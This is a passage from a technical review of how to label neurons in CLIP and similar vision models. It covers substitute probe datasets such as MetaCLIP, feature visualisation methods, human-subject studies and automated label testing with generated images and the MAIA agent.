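1. They rebuilt the list of 500,000 queries. It has 86,654 entries from WordNet, 251,465 single words from Wikipedia, 100,646 two-word phrases and 61,235 Wikipedia titles. OpenAI did not publish its cutoffs for phrases and titles, so the researchers estimated them.
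2. They searched English captions from Common Crawl for these entries. About half of the captions contained at least one, which left 1.6 billion pairs with an average of 3.5 matches each.
3. They applied OpenAI's limit of 20,000 pairs per entry by sampling at random, which reduced the collection to 400 million pairs.

For an entry e with nₑ matches, the chance of selection is 20,000/nₑ, or 1 if the entry has fewer than 20,000 matches. A pair stays in the collection if at least one of its entries selects it:

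> P(keep) = 1 − Πₑ [1 − min(1, 20,000 / nₑ)]

If the caption "photo of Tokyo" matches only "of" (about 120 million matches), "photo" (54 million) and "Tokyo" (713,000), the chance of keeping the pair is about 2.9 per cent, almost all of it due to "Tokyo". A caption that mentions Kunta Kinte, a character from the novel *Roots*, always stays because his name has only 201 matches.

This makes rare subjects easier to find. If 1,000 pictures in the pool show a little-known politician whose name is on the list, all of them stay while the pool shrinks to a quarter of its size. A random million images would then contain 2.5 of them on average instead of 0.6. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes this kind of selection as one step towards giving every keyword equal weight.

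The matches are still spread very unevenly across entries. About 16,000 entries had more than 20,000 matches each, and these made up roughly 95 per cent of all matches. Another 114,000 entries had none. A subject can therefore be on the query list even if the collection has no picture of it.

The biggest uncertainty is the source of the images. OpenAI may have crawled only a few websites, while MetaCLIP draws on all of Common Crawl. The 400-million-pair version uses snapshots from 2021 to 2023, after OpenAI had collected WIT. Even with a perfect copy of OpenAI's query list, MetaCLIP would therefore contain different images.

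Xu and colleagues released their code and the number of matches for each entry, but not a set of images. Outsiders can run the code on CommonPool. When the researchers did this, a billion selected pairs gave about the same accuracy as their own 400 million. They suspect CommonPool has a hidden bias because its makers kept only image addresses beginning with "http", which leaves out the relative addresses that many good websites use.

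### Similar accuracy from different images

Models trained on MetaCLIP do at least as well as OpenAI's on average. The table compares three models of the same size, ViT-L/14, by the percentage of images they classified correctly without extra training.

| Test | CLIP (WIT) | MetaCLIP (400 million) | OpenCLIP (LAION-400M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 26 tests | 65.7 | 67.1 | 64.5 |
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 76.2 | 72.7 |
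| Bird species | 63.3 | 75.9 | 73.9 |
| Car models | 77.8 | 84.7 | 89.5 |
| Facial expressions | 56.9 | 46.5 | 54.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 76.4 | 61.7 | 76.1 |
| Sentiment of sentences shown as images | 68.9 | 65.6 | 56.0 |

The averages are close, but scores on several individual tests differ by more than 10 points. OpenAI's model is much worse than the other two at recognising birds and much better than MetaCLIP at recognising facial expressions. The model trained on LAION-400M is only slightly better than chance (50 per cent) at judging the sentiment of written sentences. Some of these gaps may be noise, and the LAION-400M model also had slightly different training settings.

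The gap in facial expressions is less likely to be noise because it is 8 to 11 points at all three model sizes that Xu and colleagues tested. They blurred faces in MetaCLIP's training images, which may have contributed to the gap. But blurring can't be the whole explanation, because the version trained on 2.5 billion pairs also had blurred faces and scored 55.1 per cent.

MetaCLIP's better results are evidence that its images differ from OpenAI's. With the smaller ViT-B/32 model, MetaCLIP beat CLIP on ImageNet by 2.1 points, while retraining with different random starting values changed the score by only about 0.1. If the two training sets were random samples from the same source, the scores should be much closer.

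Even if models trained on two collections get identical scores, the collections may contain different images. A model can learn to recognise dogs from family photos or from pet-food adverts and score the same. The adverts might also teach it to connect dogs with brand names, which a test of dog recognition would not reveal. Accuracy on bird species is almost no help in estimating how many pictures of Spider-Man a collection contains.

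### Building and checking a probe set

Since each collection has different gaps, the safest approach is to use several and check how much the choice matters.

1. **Combine sources.** Start with a random sample of a few million CommonPool images, which no CLIP model selected. Add ImageNet for objects and animals, and YFCC100M for ordinary photos. Video frames may add further variety, since Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, in *LAION Big Video Dataset*, found that they look different from standard web images. Record where each image came from.
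2. **Check the activation range.** Compare the neuron's highest activations in each source, and don't rely on a source that falls far short of the others.
3. **Search for suspected facets.** If a neuron responds to a celebrity's face, search for the celebrity's name, merchandise and caricatures. Collect the images before looking at their activations, and keep them separate from the random samples, because they show what the neuron can respond to but not how often it does.
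4. **Compare labels.** Label the neuron separately with each source. If the labels differ by more than chance would explain, report all of them or find a description that covers them.
5. **State the population.** Say which images the label describes, including the collection, version, filters, download date and sample size.

The second step requires raw activations because a neuron's standard deviation, the unit in OpenAI's plots, depends on the probe set. A Trump neuron would vary much less on wildlife photographs than on news photographs, so an activation of 30 standard deviations could be a much weaker response on the wildlife photographs.

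Even an ideal stand-in won't reach the top of a neuron's activation range. If a researcher drew a million images at random from WIT, each of the remaining 399 million would have a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of activating a given neuron more than every sampled image, ignoring ties. On average, about 399 of them would do so. Missing them matters only if they show something new. If the top images in samples of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million all show the same kind of thing, a larger sample from the same source is less likely to change the label.

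For the third step, searching captions is better than searching with CLIP. LAION's tool for finding images by their CLIP representations is convenient, but it returns images that CLIP already scores as good matches. A search for "iPod" could return apples with notes on them and miss real iPods that CLIP doesn't recognise. A caption search has its own errors, but they don't depend on the model under study.

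### Stating which images a label describes

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied how neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code-writing language model, respond to Python constructs such as the "for" loop. OpenCoder's training data was not available, so Wilam used 253,398 public Python files as a stand-in.

Wilam measured how often these files contained various names, levels of nesting and neighbouring constructs, then generated short programs with these features at the same rates, rather than feeding the files to the model directly. He recorded every choice so that other researchers can see which population of programs the results apply to.

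For each construct, Wilam compared programs that use it with programs where the same word appears in another role, such as "for" in a comment. The difference in each neuron's average activation, measured against that neuron's usual variation, gives a profile with one number per neuron. He then repeated this with a second set of programs and measured the distance between the two profiles:

> d = √[2(1 − cos)]

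Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two profiles. The distance shows how much a profile changes when someone draws new programs from the same population, so Wilam uses it as a unit for judging other changes.

Because Wilam had recorded every choice, he could also reweight the mix of programs without running the model again. This moved the profiles by a median of 2.34 units, and only 4 of 188 moved by less than one. The choice of population therefore affected the profiles more than random sampling did. But the two sets of programs shared the same basic structures, so d probably understates how much the profiles would change with entirely new programs.

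Researchers could do something similar for CLIP by recording the type of each probe image. Suppose a sample is 80 per cent photographs, 15 per cent graphics and 5 per cent pictures of text, and a neuron fires for 0.1 per cent of the photographs and graphics and 2 per cent of the text pictures. Text then accounts for 51 per cent of the images that activate the neuron. If only 1 per cent of WIT's images were pictures of text and 84 per cent were photographs, the figure for WIT would be 17 per cent. The label "text" would then describe the neuron's typical input in the sample but not in WIT.

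Researchers can try a range of plausible percentages to see whether the label changes. But weighting can't show that the neuron responds to a kind of image the sample lacks, such as pictures of text.

Wilam reports that he did not measure how much his public files differ from OpenCoder's training data, which covered 607 programming languages. This difference is also unknown for CLIP, but researchers could estimate it using models with public training data. They could take an open model trained on LAION-400M and label its neurons with random images from LAION-400M, then repeat the labeling with an equally large sample from each of ImageNet, YFCC100M and CommonPool. The dataset whose labels were most similar to the LAION-400M labels would be the best substitute for that model.

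Schuhmann et al. and Xu et al. had both the models and the data for such a test, but they compared the models' accuracy, not their neurons' labels. The image set that wins such a test might still not be the best choice for OpenAI's CLIP. CommonPool would have an advantage with LAION-400M because both come from Common Crawl, and it might not have that advantage with WIT.

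## Can an image optimised from scratch show what a neuron detects?

The kind of picture that a CLIP neuron responds to most may not be in any public collection. Feature visualisation avoids searching for it by optimising an image from scratch to activate the neuron strongly. This requires the trained network, which OpenAI published, but no probe set. It also requires assumptions about what pictures look like, which researchers often take from photographs.

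### From noise to a picture

*Feature Visualization* uses the gradient of a neuron's activation. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased.

1. Fill an image x with random noise.
2. Run x through the network to get the activation f(x).
3. Work backwards through the network to compute the gradient, ∇f(x).
4. Change every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
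5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often hundreds or thousands of times.

In symbols, each round replaces x with

> x + η ∇f(x)

where η sets the size of the step. Olah and colleagues show one image after 0, 4, 48 and 2,048 rounds.

When a filter produces a grid of activations, f is often their mean. A second copy of a pattern then raises f about as much as the first, which helps explain why many optimised images repeat the same eye or feather across the picture.

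Optimising an image without constraints produces mostly noise. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and the gradient's entries have an average size of 0.01. Changing every value by 1/255, which nobody would notice, could raise the activation by about 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9. Drawing a recognisable spider takes much larger, coordinated changes. Optimisation makes whichever changes raise the activation fastest, so it tends to produce a fine pattern instead.

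*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) connects these patterns with adversarial examples, images with tiny changes chosen to fool a network. The patterns are less common in networks trained to resist such changes. They activate the neuron strongly, but ordinary pictures hardly ever contain them, so they do little to explain how the neuron responds to ordinary pictures.

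### Every constraint is an assumption about images

Researchers can subtract a penalty R(x) for images that look unnatural:

> optimised image = the x that maximises f(x) − λR(x)

Here λ sets how much the penalty counts. They can also restrict the changes the procedure makes, or the images it can reach.

| Constraint | Assumption about images | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image in each round | Small movements don't change what a picture shows | Responses that depend on exact position |
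| Blur the image or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels | Neighbouring pixels are usually similar | Edges, fine textures, small print |
| Optimise a decorrelated code instead of pixels | Broad shading is stronger than fine detail | Fine detail |
| Optimise the input to an image generator | Pictures resemble those the generator learned from | Anything the generator can't draw |

The decorrelated code describes an image as a sum of waves. Some are broad and shade the whole picture, while others alternate from one pixel to the next. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so altering a single pixel is an unusual change. Altering a broad wave is a much more natural one. The image is

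> x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where z holds the numbers to optimise and w gives more weight to broad waves. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and F⁻¹, the inverse Fourier transform, adds up the waves to make an image. A step of a given size in z now changes broad shading more than fine detail. The procedure can still draw fine detail if the gradient keeps favouring it over many rounds.

A penalty also implies a view of how common different images are. If p(x) is a probability proportional to exp(−R(x)), then maximising f(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as maximising

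> f(x) + λ log p(x)

Optimisation therefore replaces the distribution of a public collection with one implied by the penalty. One advantage is that a smoothness penalty treats a smooth spider and a smooth superhero alike, whereas the facet that dominates the results from a probe set can depend on how many pictures of each the set contains. But smoothness is a poor description of images on the web. The penalty counts against small print and line drawings, which matters because some CLIP neurons respond to writing and comics.

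Using an image generator gives the most realistic results. *DEXTER* (2025), for example, optimises a text prompt for a diffusion model. But Fel and colleagues warn that the neuron's contribution is then difficult to separate from the generator's.

The starting image can also affect the result. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises sparse autoencoder features of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It generates a picture while boosting the feature, then optimises from that picture, rather than from noise, for 100 steps. This probably makes the final image more readable, but some of what it shows may come from the starting picture.

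### Steering towards one facet

Neurons with several facets cause another problem. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues explain that the procedure often draws several facets on top of one another, which makes no sense, or draws only one. Earlier researchers had tried starting from varied top-activating images, which requires a probe set, or rewarding differences in the activations of earlier layers. Goh and colleagues instead steered the image towards a theme, such as faces or text, by maximising

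> f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

In this formula, f covers only the last part of the route from image to neuron.

- **g(x)** is the list of activations that image x produces in an earlier layer.
- **f(g(x))** is the neuron's activation, which ordinary feature visualisation maximises on its own.
- **∇f(g(x))** gives the rate at which the neuron's activation would rise if each earlier activation increased.
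- **g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))** multiplies each earlier activation by that rate, which gives a rough estimate of its contribution to the neuron.
- **w** holds the weights of a linear probe trained on the earlier layer to tell pictures of the theme from ordinary pictures.
- **The dot** multiplies each contribution by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the earlier layer has three units, for eyes, letter strokes and hair, with activations of 2, 3 and 4. The neuron's gradients with respect to these units are 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives contributions of 1, 1.2 and 0. With face weights of 1, −0.5 and 1, the second part of the formula is 1 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.4. Drawing more hair would not raise this value, because the gradient for hair is 0.

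A simpler formula, f(g(x)) + w · g(x), would reward hair because hair is typical of faces, even though this neuron doesn't respond to it. Goh and colleagues tried the simpler formula and got much worse images. They believe the gradient helps by filtering out activations that don't contribute to the neuron.

The weights w have to come from pictures, so the choice of dataset matters again. The architecture, indoor and nature facets used SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. The pose facet used boxed regions from Pascal VOC2012, and the face facet used a mixture of FairFace and Flickr-Faces-HQ. An outsider can use the same public collections, but someone must think of a theme and find pictures of it before the method can draw that facet.

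Another collection might also give very different weights for the same theme, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found when they learned concept directions from ADE20k and Pascal. A face direction learned from comics could differ greatly from one learned from portrait photographs, and might suit Spider-Man's masked face better. The gradient filter may reduce the effect of such differences on the final image. Relearning a facet from a second collection and comparing the images it produces for the same neurons could test this.

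### Finding something nobody searched for

The best argument for feature visualisation is that it can show researchers something they would not have looked for. One of the first images that Goh and colleagues made for a South Africa neuron contained the word "Imbewu". They didn't know the word, which turned out to be the title of a South African television drama.

The methods that choose from a list would probably have missed it. "Imbewu" is unlikely to be on CLIP-Dissect's default list of common English words, and nobody would search for pictures of a programme they had never heard of. A large web collection might include a poster or screenshot, but the picture would also have to rank among the neuron's top-activating images, and someone would have to notice the title. The optimised image showed the word without needing a word list or an existing picture of the programme.

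This is only one example, and the researchers don't report how often optimised images contained words that meant nothing. But a word such as "Imbewu" is easy to check by drawing it in black on white, feeding the image to the encoder and comparing the activation with those for other words of similar length. Testing stills from the programme would show whether the neuron also responds to it without the title.

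Feature visualisation can also help when top-activating images are ambiguous. One neuron in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, responds to cat heads and cars. It could be detecting two separate things or something they share, since a cat's eyes look a bit like headlights. The optimised images showed a complete cat's head with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car, so Goh and colleagues concluded that the neuron responds to two separate things.

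Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, studied a neuron in a ResNet-18 classifier whose top-activating images from ImageNet's validation set gave no sign of spiders, one of the concepts they attribute to it. Their method optimises an image for the neuron and a chosen category together, by maximising

> (CLIP similarity + ε) × (neuron's activation + γ × category score)

CLIP similarity measures how well the image matches the category's name, and ε and γ are adjustable constants. An image optimised partly to look like a spider may look like one whatever the neuron detects, so its appearance proves little. The neuron's activation, which Ju and colleagues give beside each image, is more informative. If the neuron belonged to CLIP, using CLIP to guide the optimisation would also risk the shared errors that affect automatic labels.

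### Vision transformers

The CLIP researchers had trouble with their largest models, and later work suggests a possible cause. When Fel and colleagues used the decorrelated code on a vision transformer, the images had far more fine detail than ImageNet photographs, which they did not see with older networks such as VGG. They suggest that giving more weight to broad waves no longer works in very deep networks, and they report that adding more random shifts and rotations doesn't solve the problem. They tested image classifiers, so CLIP's trouble may have another cause.

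Their alternative, MACO, fixes how strong each wave is and optimises only its phase, which determines where its peaks and troughs fall:

> x = F⁻¹(r exp(iφ))

The strengths r are averages over natural images, such as those in ImageNet, and φ holds the phases. Fixing r prevents fine noise from dominating the image, and it suits human viewers because people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO also uses random crops and added noise.

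An average over ImageNet contains no picture of a dog or a car, so it reveals much less about the dataset than a set of reference images would. But the average still describes photographs. Logos and printed words have flat areas and sharp edges, so the strengths of their waves may be quite different. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that images may need to depart from the natural average to reveal some of what a network uses.

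In a test of MACO, six other classifiers were shown images generated from category units in a vision transformer. They recognised the right category in 48 to 84 per cent of cases, compared with 25 to 62 per cent for images made with the decorrelated code. Other classifiers should recognise images that show the object itself, but they could also respond this way to a pattern that fools several networks.

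*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gets more recognisable images by not maximising the activation. For a neuron in the middle of a network, it works as follows.

1. Cut ImageNet's training pictures into patches and keep the 50 that activate the neuron most, with at most one from each picture.
2. Record the activations these patches produce in earlier layers, weighted by how relevant each is to the neuron.
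3. Sort each unit's values over the positions in the patch, and average the sorted lists over the 50 patches.
4. Optimise a new image so that its sorted values match these averages.

Suppose a unit's averages are 0, 1 and 5, and the new image gives 3, 0 and 9 at three positions. Sorting pairs 0 with 0, 3 with 1 and 9 with 5, so the mean squared error is (0 + 4 + 16) / 3 ≈ 6.7. The error doesn't depend on where the strong response is, but an image with the same pattern at every position would have too many high values and therefore a large error.

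A separate CLIP model then classified images made for ImageNet's category units. The table shows the percentage it classified correctly.

| Network | Real photographs | VITAL | MACO | Decorrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/32 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 17.5 | 10.3 |

VITAL's improvement is large, but it comes from using reference images again. For category units, these are random photographs of the category, so the result unsurprisingly resembles the category. For other neurons, they are the top-activating patches. With ImageNet patches, the image for CLIP's Spider-Man neuron would probably show spiders or webs, because ImageNet has few comics. The image would summarise what the search found and could not reveal that a facet was missing.

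VITAL's user study has a related weakness. In one part, 58 people rated how well an image made for a neuron matched patches that strongly activate it. They preferred VITAL's images to MACO's, but VITAL had optimised its images to match such patches. A separate task, in which people described images of categories without seeing the category names, is more convincing. Their descriptions were closer to the correct names for VITAL's images than for those of the other methods.

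Even VITAL failed to show some ViT-L/32 categories clearly, including scorpions and water snakes. Görgün and colleagues leave CLIP's vision transformers to future work. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) extends optimisation to middle layers in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Still, most of the measured success on transformers concerns category units in ImageNet classifiers, where each unit's category is already known. This is weaker evidence that optimisation works for CLIP neurons, which have no such labels.

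### Activations beyond those of photographs

An optimised image can activate a unit much more strongly than a photograph does. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts brain activity from video. The predicted response in a face-selective brain area was about four times as strong for an optimised image as for a portrait photograph. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. The comparison used only one photograph, so others might have come closer.

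The gap depends heavily on the constraints. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops, its added noise and its mask that hides unimportant areas, the average output of the category units rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images looked less natural by both of the study's measures. Görgün and colleagues compared optimised images for 90 ResNet-50 neurons with each neuron's 50 top-activating photographs. They measured AUROC, the chance that an optimised image activates the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen one of those photographs. It was 0.56 for VITAL but only 0.26 for MACO, so MACO's images usually activated the neuron less than its top photographs did.

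Feature visualisation may produce an image that activates a CLIP neuron far more than anything in the public collection used in place of the undisclosed training data. The collection may lack the right kind of picture, or the optimised image may be more extreme than any real picture. Making or finding ordinary pictures of whatever the optimised image seems to show would help to separate these explanations. If those pictures also activate the neuron more than the collection's top images, the collection lacks pictures that strongly activate the neuron.

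### Do people learn more from real or optimised images?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimised images help people predict what a neuron will do, using neurons from many layers of InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images, either ImageNet photographs or optimised images, that activated a neuron very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the neuron more.

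In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent with real ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and participants were close to that without reference images. Optimised images therefore helped a lot, but participants made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with real ones. They were also less confident with optimised images and took about 3.7 seconds longer on average when they answered correctly.

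A second experiment with 23 people got similar results. Experts did no better than laypeople. When people saw just one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent with an optimised image and 73 per cent with a real one. This matters because many publications show only one optimised image per neuron.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task on a much larger scale, testing 767 units in nine networks. It collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. The networks included a CLIP ResNet and a CLIP vision transformer, which the paper describes as trained on 400 million LAION images.

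Real images gave accuracies of about 80 per cent across the networks. Optimised images were less helpful in all seven networks where the researchers tested them, including the CLIP ResNet. The researchers had tuned the settings for each unit so that its optimised images activated it at least as strongly as the best photographs. Strong activation was therefore not enough to make an image informative.

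Zimmermann and colleagues did not test optimised images for the two vision transformers. The usual method gave incoherent pictures, and an existing method for transformers worked only if it added large amounts of noise during optimisation, which they considered close to a random search for activating images. The human evidence on transformers comes from Fel and colleagues, who tested 174 people on category units. Participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. Images from MACO helped significantly more than images from the older method, which were not significantly better than no images. The transformer was still harder to understand than the two convolutional networks.

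The CLIP ResNet results also suggest that real and optimised images don't make the same units easy to understand. Across units, the rank correlation between people's accuracy with real images and with optimised ones was only 0.11. Random variation in people's answers would lower this figure, but the low correlation still gives some reason to look at both kinds of image.

These experiments favour real images because the reference and test photographs both came from ImageNet. Suppose a neuron detects feathers. Its top-activating photographs show birds, and so does the test photograph that activates it most. Someone who thinks the neuron detects birds would still choose correctly. An optimised image might show only feathers, which is a better explanation but may be harder to match with a whole bird.

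For CLIP, this advantage might shrink or disappear if the reference images come from ImageNet but the test images are comics, adverts and screenshots. ImageNet's photographs might then mislead people about what the neuron does, while an optimised image with a word or logo might help. Neither study ran this test on InceptionV1 or CLIP, so they can't show which kind of image better explains CLIP's behaviour on images from the web.

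Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder by keeping the same reference images but choosing test images with less extreme activations. Accuracy fell sharply with real reference images, and fell close to chance with optimised ones for the ordinary ResNet. People could recognise a neuron's strongest responses but often couldn't predict its weaker ones, which are far more common for a neuron like CLIP's Africa neuron.

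*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* says that optimisation takes less computation than searching a large dataset. That may be true for one neuron, but a single search covers every neuron in a network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running ImageNet's training set through one network took at most four hours on a graphics processor. For most of their networks, optimising images for 100 units took 25 processors about 12 hours, or 300 processor-hours. Much of that time probably went on tuning, which repeated the optimisation several times for each unit.

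### Does the network process both kinds of image alike?

If an optimised image for "cat" shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*, using images optimised for the network's category units with the standard method.

For each layer, they compared how two images rank the layer's units from least to most active. They then put the result on a common scale:

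> similarity = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_opt is the average rank correlation between photographs of a category and the optimised images for it. The other two terms compare pairs of photographs, from the same category (s_same) or from different categories (s_diff). The score is 1 when optimised images resemble photographs of their category as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 when the optimised images resemble them no more than photographs from other categories do.

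The score was close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network, where an optimised image of a cat resembled a photograph of a cat about as little as a photograph of a pizza would. It rose only in the last third. The optimised images therefore produced a high activation for the right category, but mostly through different units from those that photographs activate.

Some difference is reasonable, because photographs of cats share sofas and carpets as well as whiskers, and a good optimised image should leave out the background. But whiskers and paws should still activate the units that detect them, so missing backgrounds probably can't explain scores near 0 in so many layers. The result covers only one network and one optimisation method. Newer methods might do better, but VITAL, for instance, explicitly matches activations in earlier layers, so a good score from it would be less impressive.

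Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what the most extreme images can reveal. Suppose someone knows the images that give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, 10 and 0. If they guess that a new image will give an activation of 5, they can't be wrong by more than 5. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. A neuron that responds to every picture of a spider could have the same optimised image as one that responds only to one exact arrangement of pixels.

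This is a worst case. Optimised images did help people in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, so they carry some information about real networks. But random probe images have an advantage, because Yan and colleagues' bound limits the sampling error for the distribution the images came from. The bound doesn't apply to an optimised image, which isn't a random sample.

Someone who can modify a network can also make its feature visualisations misleading while barely changing how it handles ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualisations to explore a network, but not to confirm claims about it, and always combining them with other evidence such as real images. The Imbewu image fits this advice because it suggested a word that researchers could then test directly.

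This check would be harder to run on CLIP because it needs real pictures of whatever the neuron detects, and outsiders would have to take them from a public collection. If an optimised image and the collection's top-activating images activated different units, the optimised image might be an artefact, or it might show a facet that the collection lacks.

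## Can generated images and follow-up experiments test a label?

Top-activating images and feature visualisations can suggest a label for a neuron, but the label may describe only the images that were available. To test it, researchers can generate some images that should activate the neuron and some that shouldn't, measure the activations, and revise the label if the results don't match. A text-to-image model can produce images that a public collection lacks, so this approach partly compensates for the lack of access to CLIP's training images.

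### Testing the label "spider"

Suppose a researcher has labelled the Spider-Man neuron "spider" after probing it with wildlife photographs. The label predicts a strong response to the animal but not to a person in a Spider-Man costume, and it may or may not cover the written word "spider". The researcher tests the animal, the costume and the word separately, pairing each test image with a control that differs only in the feature being tested. The activations below are invented averages over 50 images.

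| What varies | Test image | Control image | Test activation | Control activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Spider on a wall | Beetle on the same wall | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Costume | Person dressed as Spider-Man | Same person dressed as another superhero | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Written word | Sign reading "spider" | Same sign reading "rocket" | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The label is right about the animal but leaves out what the neuron responds to most strongly. The label "spiders, Spider-Man or the word 'spider'" would predict all three results. Without the controls, the same activations could have come from a neuron that responds to small dark animals, superheroes and writing in general.

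The costume needs a further test because it includes a spider emblem and a web pattern. The researcher could replace the emblem with a plain circle, and then the web pattern with stripes. If the activation fell sharply, the neuron might be responding only to the spider and web on the costume, not to the character.

Using more images also makes the estimated difference between groups more precise. If activations within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference in means is 1.5 × √(2/50) = 0.3 with 50 images per group and 1.5 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.95 with five.

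Testing one thing at a time can miss a neuron that needs two things together. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.3 for a dog, 0.2 for a leash, 0.1 for neither and 4.0 for a dog on a leash. The combined effect is

> f(both) − f(dog) − f(leash) + f(neither) = 4.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.6

Separate tests of dogs and leashes would have suggested that the neuron responds to neither.

### Scoring a label with generated images

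*CoSy* turns part of this procedure into a score. A text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), draws 50 images of whatever the label describes. The method then compares the neuron's activations on these images with its activations on a control set of real photographs. One score is AUC (the same measure as AUROC), with the generated images as the examples of the concept. The other is the mean activation difference:

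> MAD = (mean for generated images − mean for controls) / standard deviation for controls

If generated spiders average 4.1 and the control photographs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, MAD is 3.

The researchers tested both scores on 50 category units in each of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct labels are known. The correct category names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, while random names scored 0.44 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

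They then scored labels for 50 neurons in each of six networks, none of them CLIP. CLIP-Dissect's average AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, and MILAN's from 0.44 to 0.65. INVERT, which chooses from a dataset's category names, scored 0.73 to 0.96. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the test itself, because its labels included "white areas" and "nothing", which are very hard to generate images of.

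The control photographs in *CoSy* should represent the network's training data, which is undisclosed for CLIP. The test images, unlike the controls, are generated, so a CLIP neuron that responds to glossy digital art could score well with almost any label. The low scores for random names suggest that this was not a problem for ImageNet category units, but those units were unlikely to detect digital art. Making the control images with the same generator would remove most of this difference.

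AUC also hardly penalises a label that is too narrow. Suppose every generated spider image activates the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of the control images do, and the other 1 per cent show Spider-Man and activate it even more. The label "spider" would score 0.99, and "tarantula" might score just as high. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither AUC nor MAD passes all the sanity checks that Oikarinen and colleagues proposed for such measures.

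### An agent that runs its own experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent, MAIA, that automates the whole cycle of proposing and testing labels. MAIA uses GPT-4V to write short programs that run experiments on a neuron.

1. MAIA usually starts with the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the neuron most.
2. It lists several hypotheses about what they have in common.
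3. It generates images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, or edits images with a second model, to test the hypotheses.
4. It reads the activations, revises the list and continues until it settles on a description.

In an example from MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased a neuron's activation. To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can use a copy of GPT-4V that has not seen the hypotheses to describe the images.

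Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three networks: an ImageNet classifier (ResNet-152), a vision transformer trained without labels (DINO) and CLIP's ResNet-50. These neurons have no known correct labels, so the researchers measured how well each description predicted activations on new images. They compared MAIA's descriptions with MILAN's for every neuron. For a quarter of the neurons, they also included descriptions from human experts who used MAIA's tools.

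GPT-4 turned each description into prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven neutral ones, so three descriptions produced 42 prompts. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that fitted each label best and the seven that fitted it worst. The table gives the difference in CLIP's average activation between the two groups of generated images, calculated from the paper's results for each block of layers.

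| Block of CLIP's ResNet-50 | Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.26 | 3.51 | 3.63 |

In the last block, MAIA's labels predicted activations about as well as the experts' labels and clearly better than MILAN's. In the first two blocks, none of the labels helped much in predicting activations. The experts labelled only two or three neurons in the first block, so their negative score there is weak evidence.

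For CLIP, the difference was 0.44 when MAIA could use only real ImageNet images and 1.87 when it could use only generated ones. For ResNet-152, which was trained on ImageNet, the figures were much closer, at 1.99 and 2.23. One would expect this if ImageNet lacks many of the things that CLIP's neurons respond to. But the comparison covered only a quarter of the neurons, and scoring labels on generated images may favour labels that MAIA found with generated images.

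Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons whose true labels were known, built from a model that finds objects described in words. Some neurons responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present. Human judges compared descriptions with the true label and preferred MAIA's to MILAN's in 73 per cent of comparisons, and to the experts' in 53 per cent. The model had to recognise every concept reliably, so the set contains simple things like stripes and dogs. CLIP's neurons for celebrities or regions may be harder to describe.

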